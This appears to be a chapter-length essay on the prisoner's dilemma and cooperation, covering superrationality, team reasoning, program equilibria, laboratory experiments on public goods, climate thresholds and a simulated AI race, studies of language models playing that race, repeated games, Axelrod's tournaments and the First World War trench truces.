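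Hofstadter replies to the point about the envelopes that whatever logic leads me to defect has already led the others to defect. When a schoolgirl corrects her answer from 49 to 39, she should also change what she expects the other children to have written, even though her correction doesn't affect their answers. This is true, but a causal theorist can accept it and still defect, regretting that the others are probably as rational as he is. Later work hasn't settled the dispute, but it has shown more exactly where the two sides disagree. Fourny (2017) proved that in symmetric games superrational choices satisfy a standard of rationality that Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass had defined for players who assume that their choices depend on one another. Superrationality is therefore coherent if one grants this assumption, which causal theorists reject.

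Many people, though not all, find the evidential case for cooperating strong when the players are exact copies. For two ordinary strangers, the case is weak on either theory, because neither has much reason to think the other's choice will match hers five times in seven.

*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) offers a causal version of the idea, explaining cooperation by supposing that players do not take their intentions to be completely hidden. A player who thinks of switching from cooperation to defection may fear that the other will notice and switch too. With Hofstadter's payoffs, a player who expects cooperation gets $3 by cooperating. If the other player has a probability a of noticing the switch and defecting too, defecting yields an expected 5(1 − a) + a dollars, which is less than $3 when a is above one-half. A causal theorist can accept this reasoning, but the players'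 choices are no longer independent.

### Asking what we should do

Some economists and philosophers think game theory is mistaken even about games more basic than the prisoner's dilemma. Sugden describes two footballers on the same team who have no time to talk. One can pass left or right, and the other can run left or right. They have a 10 percent chance of scoring if both go left, an 11 percent chance if both go right, and no chance otherwise. This is a Hi-Lo game, in which two players want to make the same choice and one matching pair is better for both.

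Both players should obviously go right, but this doesn't follow from standard theory. Going right is the better choice for the passer if the probability that his teammate will go right is above 10/21, or about 48 percent. The teammate's choice depends on what he expects the passer to do, and so on without end. If both expect left, going left is rational. In Sugden's story, a coach tells the two players to go right, and one of them asks why he should. Going right will help only if his teammate does the same, and the coach hasn't given the teammate a reason either. The coach is telling them what they should do together, but the player is asking what he should do given his guess about his teammate.

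*Theories of Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden, 2007) sets out the reasoning the coach has in mind. If we all know that each member of our group identifies with it and wants what is best for it, and one combination of actions is best for the group, then each of us should do her part in that combination. Gold and Sugden call this team reasoning, and it leads the footballers to choose right.

Team reasoning also leads to cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Gold and Sugden use the payoffs T=10, R=8, P=6 and S=0, and measure what is good for the pair by the average of the two players' payoffs. The average is 8 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does, and 6 if neither does. Since the average is highest when both cooperate, a team reasoner cooperates.

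This is different from being unselfish. If each player separately tries to maximize the average, they face the following game.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 8, 8 | 5, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 5 | 6, 6 |

Altruism leaves the players with the same difficulty as Hi-Lo. An altruist who expects the other player to defect will defect too, because that gives the two of them a combined payoff of 6 rather than 5. To cooperate, the players have to ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?"

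Not every player will see the dilemma as a problem for "us". The economist Michael Bacharach compared the prisoner's dilemma to the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. Some players notice mainly that they would both gain from cooperating, while others notice mainly that the other player could double-cross them. Suppose that players who see the game as a problem for "us" cooperate and the rest defect. If w is the chance that a player sees it as a problem for "us", the pair's average payoff is 8w² + 10w(1 − w) + 6(1 − w)² = 6 − 2w + 4w². This is more than the 6 they would each get from mutual defection only if w is above one-half.

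With the robbers' payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the pair averages 2.5 when one robber betrays the other and only 1 when both confess, so Bacharach's team reasoner keeps silent even if he is almost certain of betrayal. Few people would advise this, since he gets 0 and his partner gets 5 if he is betrayed. In Sugden's version, a team reasoner does her part only if she has reason to believe that the others identify with the group and reason as she does. Gold and Sugden compare this to ratifying a treaty that takes effect only when enough countries have ratified it. This condition protects her from exploitation, but it requires evidence about the others, perhaps from long experience of how people in her town treat strangers.

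The main weakness of team reasoning as advice is that it only helps a robber who already thinks of himself as half of a pair. Bacharach didn't claim that anyone ought to identify with a particular group, or even that people can choose to. The philosopher Donald Regan went further and held that everyone should cooperate with whoever else is cooperating to bring about the best results for all, but a self-interested robber could refuse this moral demand. It also matters which group people have in mind, because managers who ask what "we" should do, and mean their own company, will compete with other companies as hard as before.

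Sugden thinks Gauthier's constrained maximizer is best understood as a cautious team reasoner, since she too looks for the best joint plan and does her part if she expects others to do theirs. Gauthier did not apply the idea to games like Hi-Lo, where he thought ordinary individual reasoning was enough.

### Programs that read each other

Computer programs can have evidence about each other that people lack. In Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), two programmers must each decide whether to let others use some of their disk space. Each would rather use the other's space without sharing, so they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each hands in a program that makes the choice and can read the other program's text first. Suppose both hand in a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects.

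The two texts match, so both programs cooperate. If one programmer submits anything else, the other's program defects, and he gets at most the payoff for mutual defection, which with the robbers' numbers is 1 instead of 3. The pair is therefore a Nash equilibrium in the game of choosing programs, and Tennenholtz calls it a program equilibrium. Unlike Hofstadter's argument, this one should satisfy a causal theorist, because changing one program causes the other to act differently.

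Tennenholtz also proved that programs of this sort can support any combination of strategies that gives each player at least as much as he could secure if all the others tried to minimize his payoff. Some of these combinations are unfair. With the robbers' payoffs, a pair of programs could make A always cooperate while B defects half the time, so that A averages 1.5 and B averages 4. A has no reason to switch programs, because he would then get at most 1. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, as *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out, so the programmers still have to settle on a better equilibrium.

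Cooperation that depends on two programs having identical text is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that adding an irrelevant comment to one copy will cause the other program to defect. Each program could instead run the other to see what it does, but two such programs would simulate each other forever.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) avoids both problems with programs that search for proofs. Such a program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When two of them meet, the reasoning looks circular because each one's choice depends on the other's, but a theorem by the logician Martin Löb resolves this. Löb showed that if a formal system can prove that a statement is true if provable, then it can prove the statement itself. Take the statement that both programs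 cooperate. If there were a proof of it, each program would find the proof and cooperate, making the statement true. The system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both programs cooperate. Both programs find that proof and cooperate, even if their code differs, and neither will cooperate with a program that defects against it.

Programs can also cooperate by simulating each other, provided they sometimes stop simulating. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. If that probability is 5 percent, two such programs go through about twenty levels of simulation on average before one cooperates outright, and every level above it then cooperates too. Against a program that always defects, this program loses out 5 percent of the time.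 The simple version fails with three players because each simulation usually starts two more, so their number can grow without limit. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that a program of this kind can also cooperate with one that looks for proofs, so two programmers needn't agree on a design beforehand.

An obvious objection is that the computer reintroduces enforcement. A programmer can't change his program after reading the other one, and he can't override its output when that output is to cooperate. If he could do either, he would be back in the original dilemma. People can make roughly similar commitments. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of contracts in which each side binds itself on condition that the other does. Another example is a shop's promise to match its competitors' prices. If every shop makes the promise,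 none can win customers by charging less, and all of them can charge what a monopolist would, which resolves the shops' dilemma at their customers' expense.

### What the players must know about each other

A robber can safely act on these arguments only if he knows that the other robber is disposed to cooperate, thinks as he does, belongs to the same "we", or runs on a program he can read. Bacharach's team reasoner can sometimes cooperate without this knowledge, but he must accept that the other may exploit him. The arguments therefore count against the trap thesis, but they don't show that rational people always cooperate. Whether two players have good reason to cooperate may depend on what they know about each other as well as on the payoffs.

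The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that firms and countries may be more transparent than individuals because they often have to deliberate in public before they act. But an organization can revise a published plan the next day, which it can't do with a submitted program.

A player who intends to defect also has good reason to appear similar, open and loyal. In Gauthier's population, where half are constrained maximizers and they recognize each other 80 percent of the time, constrained maximizers do better than straightforward maximizers if defectors fool them only 20 percent of the time. If that rate rises to 30 percent, the ratio of p to q drops from 4 to about 2.7, and straightforward maximizers do better. Whether cooperation is rational then depends largely on how hard it is to fake the signs of it.

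## What people do in experiments

Armen Alchian, the economist who thought that markets would select profitable firms whatever their owners' motives, was one of the first two people to play the prisoner's dilemma. In Flood and Dresher's experiment at RAND in 1950, he played 100 rounds against a mathematician, and the two could communicate only through their choices. According to the economist Barkley Rosser's account, reprinted in Econlib (2013), the mathematician was the first to try cooperating, Alchian was slow to reciprocate, and their cooperation broke down just before the end.

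Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, gives the payoffs, which were in pennies. Alchian's come first.

| | Mathematician cooperates | Mathematician defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alchian cooperates** | ½, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Alchian defects** | 1, −1 | 0, ½ |

If both had defected every time, as the theory predicted, Alchian would have earned nothing and the mathematician 50 cents. If both had cooperated every time, they would have earned 50 cents and a dollar. They actually earned 40 and 65 cents. Both cooperated in 60 of the rounds and both defected in only 14.

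Nash, whose equilibrium Flood and Dresher were testing, objected that they had set up one long game instead of a hundred short ones. In a long game, a player can cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever. Two players who both do this are very nearly in equilibrium, so Nash expected something like it, with a burst of aggression near the end. He was more surprised by how much money the players had wasted: "One would have thought them more rational." For a better test, he recommended rotating the partners and hiding everyone's choices until the end. Flood and Dresher kept their own interpretation, and Flood's *Some Experimental Games* (1958) proposed adding a split-the-difference principle to the usual theory.

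When later experimenters had strangers play a single round, many still cooperated. *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Sally, 1995) analyzed 35 years of published experiments, in which players cooperated a little under half the time. A model of pure self-interest poorly predicted what raised or lowered that rate. It predicted the wrong direction for the effect of higher stakes, and it left out the wording of the instructions, which also affected cooperation.

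The model's predictions were least accurate about the effect of talking. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments that Sally collected, talking raised cooperation by about 40 percentage points, whereas the model predicts that unenforced promises change nothing. Across 45 comparisons of groups that could and couldn't communicate, the average effect is about one standard deviation, which means a typical player who could communicate cooperated more than about 84 percent of those who couldn't. The effect is 1.2 standard deviations when people talk face to face and about 0.5 when they write to each other. Perhaps people pick up signs of honesty from a face or voice, as Gauthier's constrained maximizers need to do. They may also feel more bound by a promise they have made aloud.

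These games are dilemmas in terms of money, though not necessarily in Binmore's sense. Still, the prediction that people facing these cash payoffs will defect is wrong about half the time.

In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2018), the economists Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette reviewed experiments in which the prisoner's dilemma continues after each round with a fixed probability, so nobody knows which round will be the last. Players cooperated more when the game was likely enough to continue for cooperation to be an equilibrium, but cooperation rates were high only when cooperating made sense even for a player with serious doubts about her partner. Repetition seems to turn the dilemma into something like a stag hunt, where both players do best by cooperating but each does badly if only the other defects, and many pairs still settle for the safer,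 worse outcome.

### Paying to punish

When people play a public goods game repeatedly, contributions usually decline. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had groups of four play ten rounds, with each player receiving 20 tokens a round. Every token put into the common pot returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens. By the tenth round, most players were contributing little or nothing.

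Fehr and Gächter also had people play ten rounds in which they could see each group member's contribution and pay to reduce anyone's earnings. A selfish player would never pay to do this in the last round, because there is no later round in which the target could contribute more. Players still did, mainly to those who had contributed less than others. In groups that stayed together, contributions rose to about 90 percent of the tokens.

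The same people took part with and without punishment, so contributions can't have declined simply because people worked out that contributing nothing would earn them the most. Many people seem willing to contribute as long as others do. If they can't punish a free rider directly, they can retaliate only by contributing less, which also hurts everyone who is still contributing.

Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange note in *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* that social scientists disagree about how well rewards and punishments work. This may be partly because the effects depend on where people play. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran a similar game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. When players could punish one another, they contributed an average of 18 of their 20 tokens in Boston and fewer than 6 in Athens. In some cities,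 players often punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more, possibly as revenge for earlier punishment, and the power to punish did little to increase cooperation. Such punishment was more common in countries with a weak rule of law and more tolerance of tax evasion and similar cheating. Letting people punish one another therefore seems to help only if they broadly agree on who deserves it.

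### When the whole group can lose

In a public goods game, slightly less cooperation makes everyone slightly poorer. With some dangers, though, little happens until a group's efforts fall short of what it needed, and then everyone loses at once. In 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues designed a game about such dangers, and *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes and repeats it. Six players receive €40 each and may pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches €120, they keep whatever they haven't paid in. If it doesn't, they lose that money with a probability of 10, 50 or 90 percent. The probability depends on the group, and players know it from the start.

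A player who pays €2 every round keeps €20 if the group succeeds. If nobody pays, each player can expect to keep €36 when the risk is 10 percent, €20 when it is 50 percent and €4 when it is 90 percent. So the group does better paying nothing when the risk is 10 percent, but everyone gains if all pay their share when it is 90 percent. No player then gains by withholding the €20, because the group would fail and that player could expect to keep only €4 of the original €40.

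None of the ten groups reached the target at a risk of 10 percent, one did at 50 percent, and only five did even at 90 percent. At 90 percent, the players had no conflict over whether to reach the target, but they could still disagree about who should pay. Any player can hold back in the hope that the others will cover the gap, and if several do so, the group runs out of time to raise the money.

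Talking also helps. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. This helped those already inclined to cooperate to persist when the fund fell behind, but had no effect on genuine free riders. Suffering some of the damage seems to help less. According to the Max Planck Society's *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection*, Milinski and Stefania Innocenti found that even repeated losses didn't reliably strengthen the efforts of groups of six. This is discouraging for anyone who expects governments to act after the first serious accident, although a small loss in a laboratory is much milder than such an accident.

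In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied what happens when people don't know how much effort is enough. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 and another ten at €1, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If a group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and made a nonbinding pledge of how many chips they would buy.

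If everyone buys 15 chips, nobody gains by buying a different number. The chips cost a student €6, and holding them back would cost her €15.75. For half of the groups, the experimenters drew the threshold at random from between 100 and 200 chips after everyone had bought. Each chip beyond the hundredth then lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point. Such a chip was worth €0.20 to the student who bought it (€0.15 in reduced risk and the usual €0.05) and €2 to the whole group. The cheap chips could take a group only to 100, and each chip after that cost €1. Uncertainty about the threshold had therefore turned the game into a prisoner's dilemma, because buying these extra chips helped the group but lost the buyer money.

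Some groups also didn't know how large the loss would be, only that it would be between €10 and €20. The table gives the averages for each kind of group.

| What the group didn't know | Target proposed | Chips pledged | Chips bought | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
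| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Cooperation collapsed when students didn't know the threshold at which the disaster would begin, but not when they didn't know how bad it would be. Students who didn't know the threshold proposed and pledged more than the others but bought about half as much. Around four in five of them bought fewer chips than they had pledged. Among those who knew the threshold, 98 percent bought at least as many as they had pledged, and the two groups that failed each did so because of one student. All the students came from the same university, so the difference in how well they kept their word probably came from the game rather than their characters. The theory predicted that students who didn't know the threshold would buy nothing, but fewer than a third of them did that.

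Later, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested narrower ranges for the threshold. Groups often succeeded if the range was narrow enough, and nearly always failed if it was wider. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* points out that people still make more effort when the threshold is uncertain than when there is no threshold, though perhaps not enough to avoid the danger.

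*The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026) counts the spread of disruptive technologies such as AI among the dangers of this kind, and notes that misinformation can make a threshold more uncertain than it needs to be. Experts disagree about whether there is a level of AI capability beyond which disaster becomes likely, and nobody knows where it would lie. Barrett and Dannenberg's evidence suggests that research locating the threshold more precisely would increase cooperation more than research showing that the disaster would be worse than people thought.

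### An AI race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to act for a company in a technological race. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onward had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average.

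In each round, players earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split them. But the winner, unlike the loser, then risked a setback that would wipe out all their points, including those from earlier rounds. The probability of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the pair, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe.

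The next table shows how many points a player can expect if both players stick to one option for the whole race.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

With a maximum risk of 10 percent, Unsafe is the dominant choice, and two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones. At 60 and 90 percent, the race looks like a stag hunt, in which a player does best by matching the other. But players can also switch options during the race. Someone who is Unsafe in one round out of nine finishes half a step ahead of an opponent who is always Safe. Even at the 90 percent level, this player has only a 10 percent chance of a setback and can expect about 99 points instead of 59. Each player is therefore tempted to be slightly less careful than the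 other.

Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90. The gap between the lowest risk level and the other two was about a third of a standard deviation. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90 percent than at 60, but they didn't. Before the race, each player had chosen among six gambles, from cautious to bold. These choices didn't predict who would choose Unsafe.

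Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for their predictions, so they looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was imitation. If a player had just chosen Safe, seeing the opponent choose Unsafe multiplied the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next by about 1.8, which would raise an even chance to 65 percent. This resembles tit-for-tat, in which a player copies the other's last move. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that strategy to be common in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. However, in an analysis that allows for some pairs being more reckless than others from the start, the multiplier falls to about 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance.

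The experiment gives some reason to think that recklessness spreads between rivals, but only a hint of the effect in the paper's title, that falling behind causes recklessness. When both players had just been Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result is barely significant, and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out what players did in the first round. Among players who had just been Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those who were *ahead* were somewhat more likely to be Unsafe again. An analysis that averages over all these situations shows no reliable effect of position.

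The race also leaves out the main reason to worry about real races, which is that an accident could hurt others. An Unsafe player could beat a Safe one to the prize, but a setback hurt only the winner. If accidents could also hurt the other player or the public, people might be more careful, or they might take more risks because others would share the harm.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player race, with 60 players for each model. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17 percent of the time and its GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose it 22 and 33 percent of the time, and three of Google's Gemini models chose it between 73 and 83 percent of the time.

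A model whose average is close to the human average may still play differently from people. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven typical patterns of play and found people in all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's players fell into three patterns and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. At every level of risk, people ranged from nearly always choosing Safe to nearly always choosing Unsafe.

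The models were also very easy to steer. When Pham and colleagues described a company's executive in the prompt as bold instead of cautious, the models they tested this way chose Unsafe 50 to 98 percentage points more often. People's own attitudes to risk, by contrast, had almost no connection with how they played. In races with three to five players, the number of rivals made no consistent difference to how often the models chose Unsafe. GPT-5-nano chose it 16 to 27 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84 to 87 percent.

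The models may not have understood what they were doing. Pham and colleagues tested whether another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time. It is much smaller than most of the seven models, so its mistakes are weak evidence about theirs. Still, the models differ so much that a simulated race could have almost any outcome, depending on which model a researcher picked and how the prompt described the players. Such simulations are a poor substitute for experiments with people, and an even worse substitute for evidence about companies.

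### From students to companies and states

Players in the AI race experiment could earn a bonus of at most £5, and Alchian and his partner played for pennies. Sally found that higher stakes don't have the effect that self-interest predicts, which is somewhat reassuring. But those stakes were limited to what an experimenter could afford to pay, and it would be rash to assume the finding holds for a company with billions of dollars at risk. Experimenters also usually tell players where the danger begins, but AI developers don't know this. That kind of uncertainty ruined cooperation among the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment.

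Companies and states are groups. In *Beyond the Group Mind* (2003), the psychologist Tim Wildschut and colleagues reviewed 130 comparisons between individuals and groups in dilemmas of this kind, and found that two groups facing each other were generally more competitive than two individuals. They attribute this to greater fear and greater greed. People expect a group to be more aggressive than a single person, so they are quicker to protect themselves against it. Members of a group can also support one another in pursuing the larger gain, and can tell themselves that they are doing it for their colleagues. Zarkesh described something similar among Anthropic's employees, who had an altruistic reason to keep their company ahead. Companies therefore probably cooperate less often than individuals, who cooperate about half the time.

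The people who decide for companies and states are also a selected group. *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game* (Milinski, 2015) divided groups of 18 into six "countries" of three players, who played three climate games of ten rounds each. In one version, each country elected a representative to decide for it and could vote that person out after each game. The players tended to elect selfish representatives, who kept contributing less than their share. Fairer representatives made up almost all of the shortfall. Everyone gained as a result, but the selfish representatives and their countries gained the most.

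This choice made sense for each country. If boards and voters choose their leaders in the same way, the people who negotiate over AI will be tougher than the average student, and they may benefit as long as most of the others give way. In Milinski's game, the fair players could make up for a few who held back. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so there may not be enough fair ones to do the same.

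## Repeated dealings and commitments made in advance

Nash's plan for a long game is to cooperate until the other player defects and then defect forever. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. Two players who both follow it may keep cooperating out of self-interest alone, because whoever defects first gains once and then does worse in every later round.

Whether the threat is enough depends on how much the players care about later rounds. A player's discount factor, written δ, is what a point in the next round is worth to her now. It reflects both her impatience and the chance that there will be no next round. If rounds are a year apart, a player who values next year's dollar at 95 cents and thinks the game has an 80 percent chance of lasting until then has a discount factor of 0.76.

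Against a grim trigger, a player who always cooperates gets R in every round, while one who defects gets T once and P from then on:

cooperate: R + δR + δ²R + ... = R/(1 − δ)

defect: T + δP + δ²P + ... = T + δP/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the robbers' payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the discount factor must be at least 2/4, or one-half. A defector gains 2 points now and loses 2 in every later round, so the later rounds together must matter at least as much as the present one. If the players differ in patience, each of them must meet the condition for cooperation to last, as Maor notes in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (2010).

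The folk theorem extends this result to many other games and outcomes. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a version for players who discount the future. If two players are patient enough, an equilibrium can give them any pair of average payoffs they could reach together, provided each gets more than the minimum the other could hold him to. In the robbers' game that minimum is 1. Both mutual cooperation and the lopsided arrangement that Tennenholtz's programs could support, in which A always cooperates and B defects half the time, meet this condition.

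Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. *Backward Induction for Repeated Games* (2018) gives the example of two players who defect in every round whatever has happened before, so neither can gain by cooperating alone, however patient they are. The folk theorem identifies which outcomes can be equilibria but, as *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) stresses, doesn't predict which of them players will reach.

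A player choosing between a grim trigger and constant defection is in a stag hunt, and the more patient she is, the less trust she needs. With a discount factor of 0.9, the grim trigger is the better plan if she thinks there is more than a 6 percent chance that the other player has chosen it too. At 0.6 the threshold is 50 percent, and at 0.5 she has to be certain. People also learn to cooperate with practice when a game is likely to continue. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that when the chance of continuing after each round is about 90 percent, 62 percent of people cooperate at the start of their first game and 81 percent at the start of their fifteenth. When the chance is about 10 percent, cooperation falls from 49 percent to 20 percent over the same number of games.

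### Secrecy, last rounds and decisive prizes

A player who can hide her defection for k rounds collects T in each of them before the punishment starts. The condition for cooperating becomes

δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the robbers' payoffs, a point received at the moment of discovery must be worth at least half as much to her as a point today. Her discount factor must therefore be at least about 0.84 if discovery takes four rounds, and at least about 0.94 if it takes twelve.

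Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026), in *Test-then-Punish*, derive a similar condition for players who must infer cheating from statistical evidence, as anti-doping agencies do from athletes' biological measurements. False alarms also make cooperation harder, because they trigger the punishment when nobody has cheated. If there is a 10 percent chance that a false alarm will ever occur, the required value of δᵏ rises from 0.5 to 0.575. Such formulas are difficult to apply to real rivals. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) covers labor markets and AI governance but measures neither the discount factor nor the chance of detection in either case.

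The argument fails if the players know which round is last. Suppose both know that it is round 100. Neither can be punished later for defecting in that round, so both will defect. Since they will do so whatever happens in round 99, defecting in round 99 goes unpunished too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The only equilibrium is for both to defect in every round.

Real players often cooperate anyway until the end is near, as Alchian and his partner did. Fudenberg and Maskin discuss one explanation, that each player sees a small chance that the other isn't a calculating egoist. If your opponent might be someone who cooperates until betrayed, you do better by cooperating for most of the game. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) offers another explanation. It assumes that a player follows the grim trigger with the same probability at every point,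 so she can't plan to drop it only in the last round. Cooperation can then survive even when the players know when the game will end. This assumption suits people who act on habit or principle, like McClennen's resolute chooser, better than people who recalculate each time.

A player who can win a decisive prize can end the game in the current round. Suppose both players have a discount factor of 0.9, so that cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.9), or 30 points. If one of them can defect to win a prize worth 40 points and leave the other unable to retaliate, she gains by defecting. With a discount factor of 0.99, cooperating forever is worth 300 points, so she gains only if the prize is worth more than that. If both players know when the prize will come within reach, they have reason to defect before then as well. In Fernández Domingos and Han's AI race, the prize for winning was also much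 larger than anything a player could earn in a single round.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod held two tournaments to find out which strategy does best in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Entrants submitted computer programs, and every program played every other, scoring 5, 3, 1 or 0 points each round. Tit for tat won both tournaments, against 13 rivals in the first and 62 in the second. Axelrod credited its success to never defecting first, retaliating at once, forgiving, not trying to outdo its opponent, and being simple.

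In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025), Knight, Campbell and colleagues got the surviving code running again and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63 percent of the reruns. A more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen, which had originally come third, won 31 percent. The mix of entries favored tit for tat, because entrants knew it had won the first tournament and many had designed their programs to cooperate with it.

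Tit for tat copes badly with mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they take turns defecting until another accident interrupts the cycle. Meanwhile they average 2.5 points a round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation. Borufsen's program could break out of such cycles, and it finished ahead of tit for tat when Knight and colleagues made 1 percent of moves go wrong. In their tournament of 272 programs without mistaken moves, Borufsen's came 16th, the highest of the original programs. Machine learning had produced most of the programs above it, and they seemed to gain partly by exploiting weaker opponents.

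Axelrod also simulated evolution by letting successful programs multiply. Binmore, in a review of Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation*, points out that tit for tat was the most common survivor but made up only a little over a sixth of the final population. When another researcher started with all the simplest programs, the unforgiving grim trigger often ended up with more than half. In much longer simulations, the winners were "mean" programs, which start by defecting and cooperate only once the opponent has shown that it will defect too. Binmore accepts only one of the virtues on Axelrod's list, retaliation, and only for two-player games, since in a larger group someone other than the victim can punish the cheat.

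### Truces in the trenches

The best-known real-world example in Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) is the Western Front in the First World War. Axelrod draws on the sociologist Tony Ashworth's study of soldiers' diaries and letters, which describes how enemy units in quiet sectors avoided hurting each other. Axelrod argues that these units were in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gained by weakening the enemy in case of a major battle, but both preferred mutual restraint to mutual killing. Unlike most soldiers, they faced the same opponents for long periods.

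Restraint often began at mealtimes or in bad weather. After commanders court-martialed soldiers for open truces, the two sides relied on tacit ones. Either could have shelled the other's ration wagons, but would then have lost its own. German snipers shot holes in cottage walls to show what they could do if provoked. Some gunners fired at the same spot at the same time every evening, which looked aggressive to headquarters but was easy for the enemy to avoid. When a battalion left the line, it explained the arrangements to its replacement.

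Commanders could not tell which soldiers were aiming to miss. One unit kept a coil of German wire and sent headquarters a piece whenever it had to prove it had patrolled no-man's-land. Raids were much harder to fake, because the ten to two hundred men who attacked an enemy trench came back with prisoners or casualties. Hundreds of raids, and the revenge that followed them, destroyed the truces. The British command hadn't planned this outcome. According to Axelrod, it ordered the raids mainly to show its French allies that it was doing its part.

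In *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, Northcott and Alexandrova (2015) argue that the theory adds little to Ashworth's history of the truces. Ashworth estimated that truces existed only about a quarter of the time, and the dilemma doesn't explain why most of the front had none. Ashworth's explanation is that elite units rarely made them. Soldiers also tended to retaliate three for one when a truce was breached, which isn't tit for tat, and truces broke down for reasons besides raids, such as tunneling under enemy trenches.

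In *Methodology as ideology*, Gelman (2008) doubts that the soldiers were in a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that holding fire immediately reduced their own risk. If he is right, the truces aren't evidence that repetition overcomes such a dilemma. Axelrod's estimate of the payoffs is too brief to rule this out. His account of the raids is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the exact payoffs. Commanders got the fighting they wanted once they ordered raids, because they could check the results.

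### Binding oneself

Players who can't count on future meetings may be able to change the game before it starts by limiting their own options. As the economist Thomas Schelling put it, in a line he quotes in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". A general who burns the bridge behind his army can no longer retreat, so an enemy who was counting on a retreat may decide not to attack. *Bargaining and Dynamic Commitment* lists other methods, such as handing the decision to someone else or making a public threat that would be embarrassing to withdraw.

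A promise is cheap talk if the player loses nothing by making or breaking it. A costly signal is an act that someone who planned to defect would not find worthwhile. It gives others evidence of a player's intentions but leaves her free to change them. A binding commitment removes the option of defecting or makes it unprofitable. A company's published safety pledge is cheap talk unless the company would lose something by making or breaking it.

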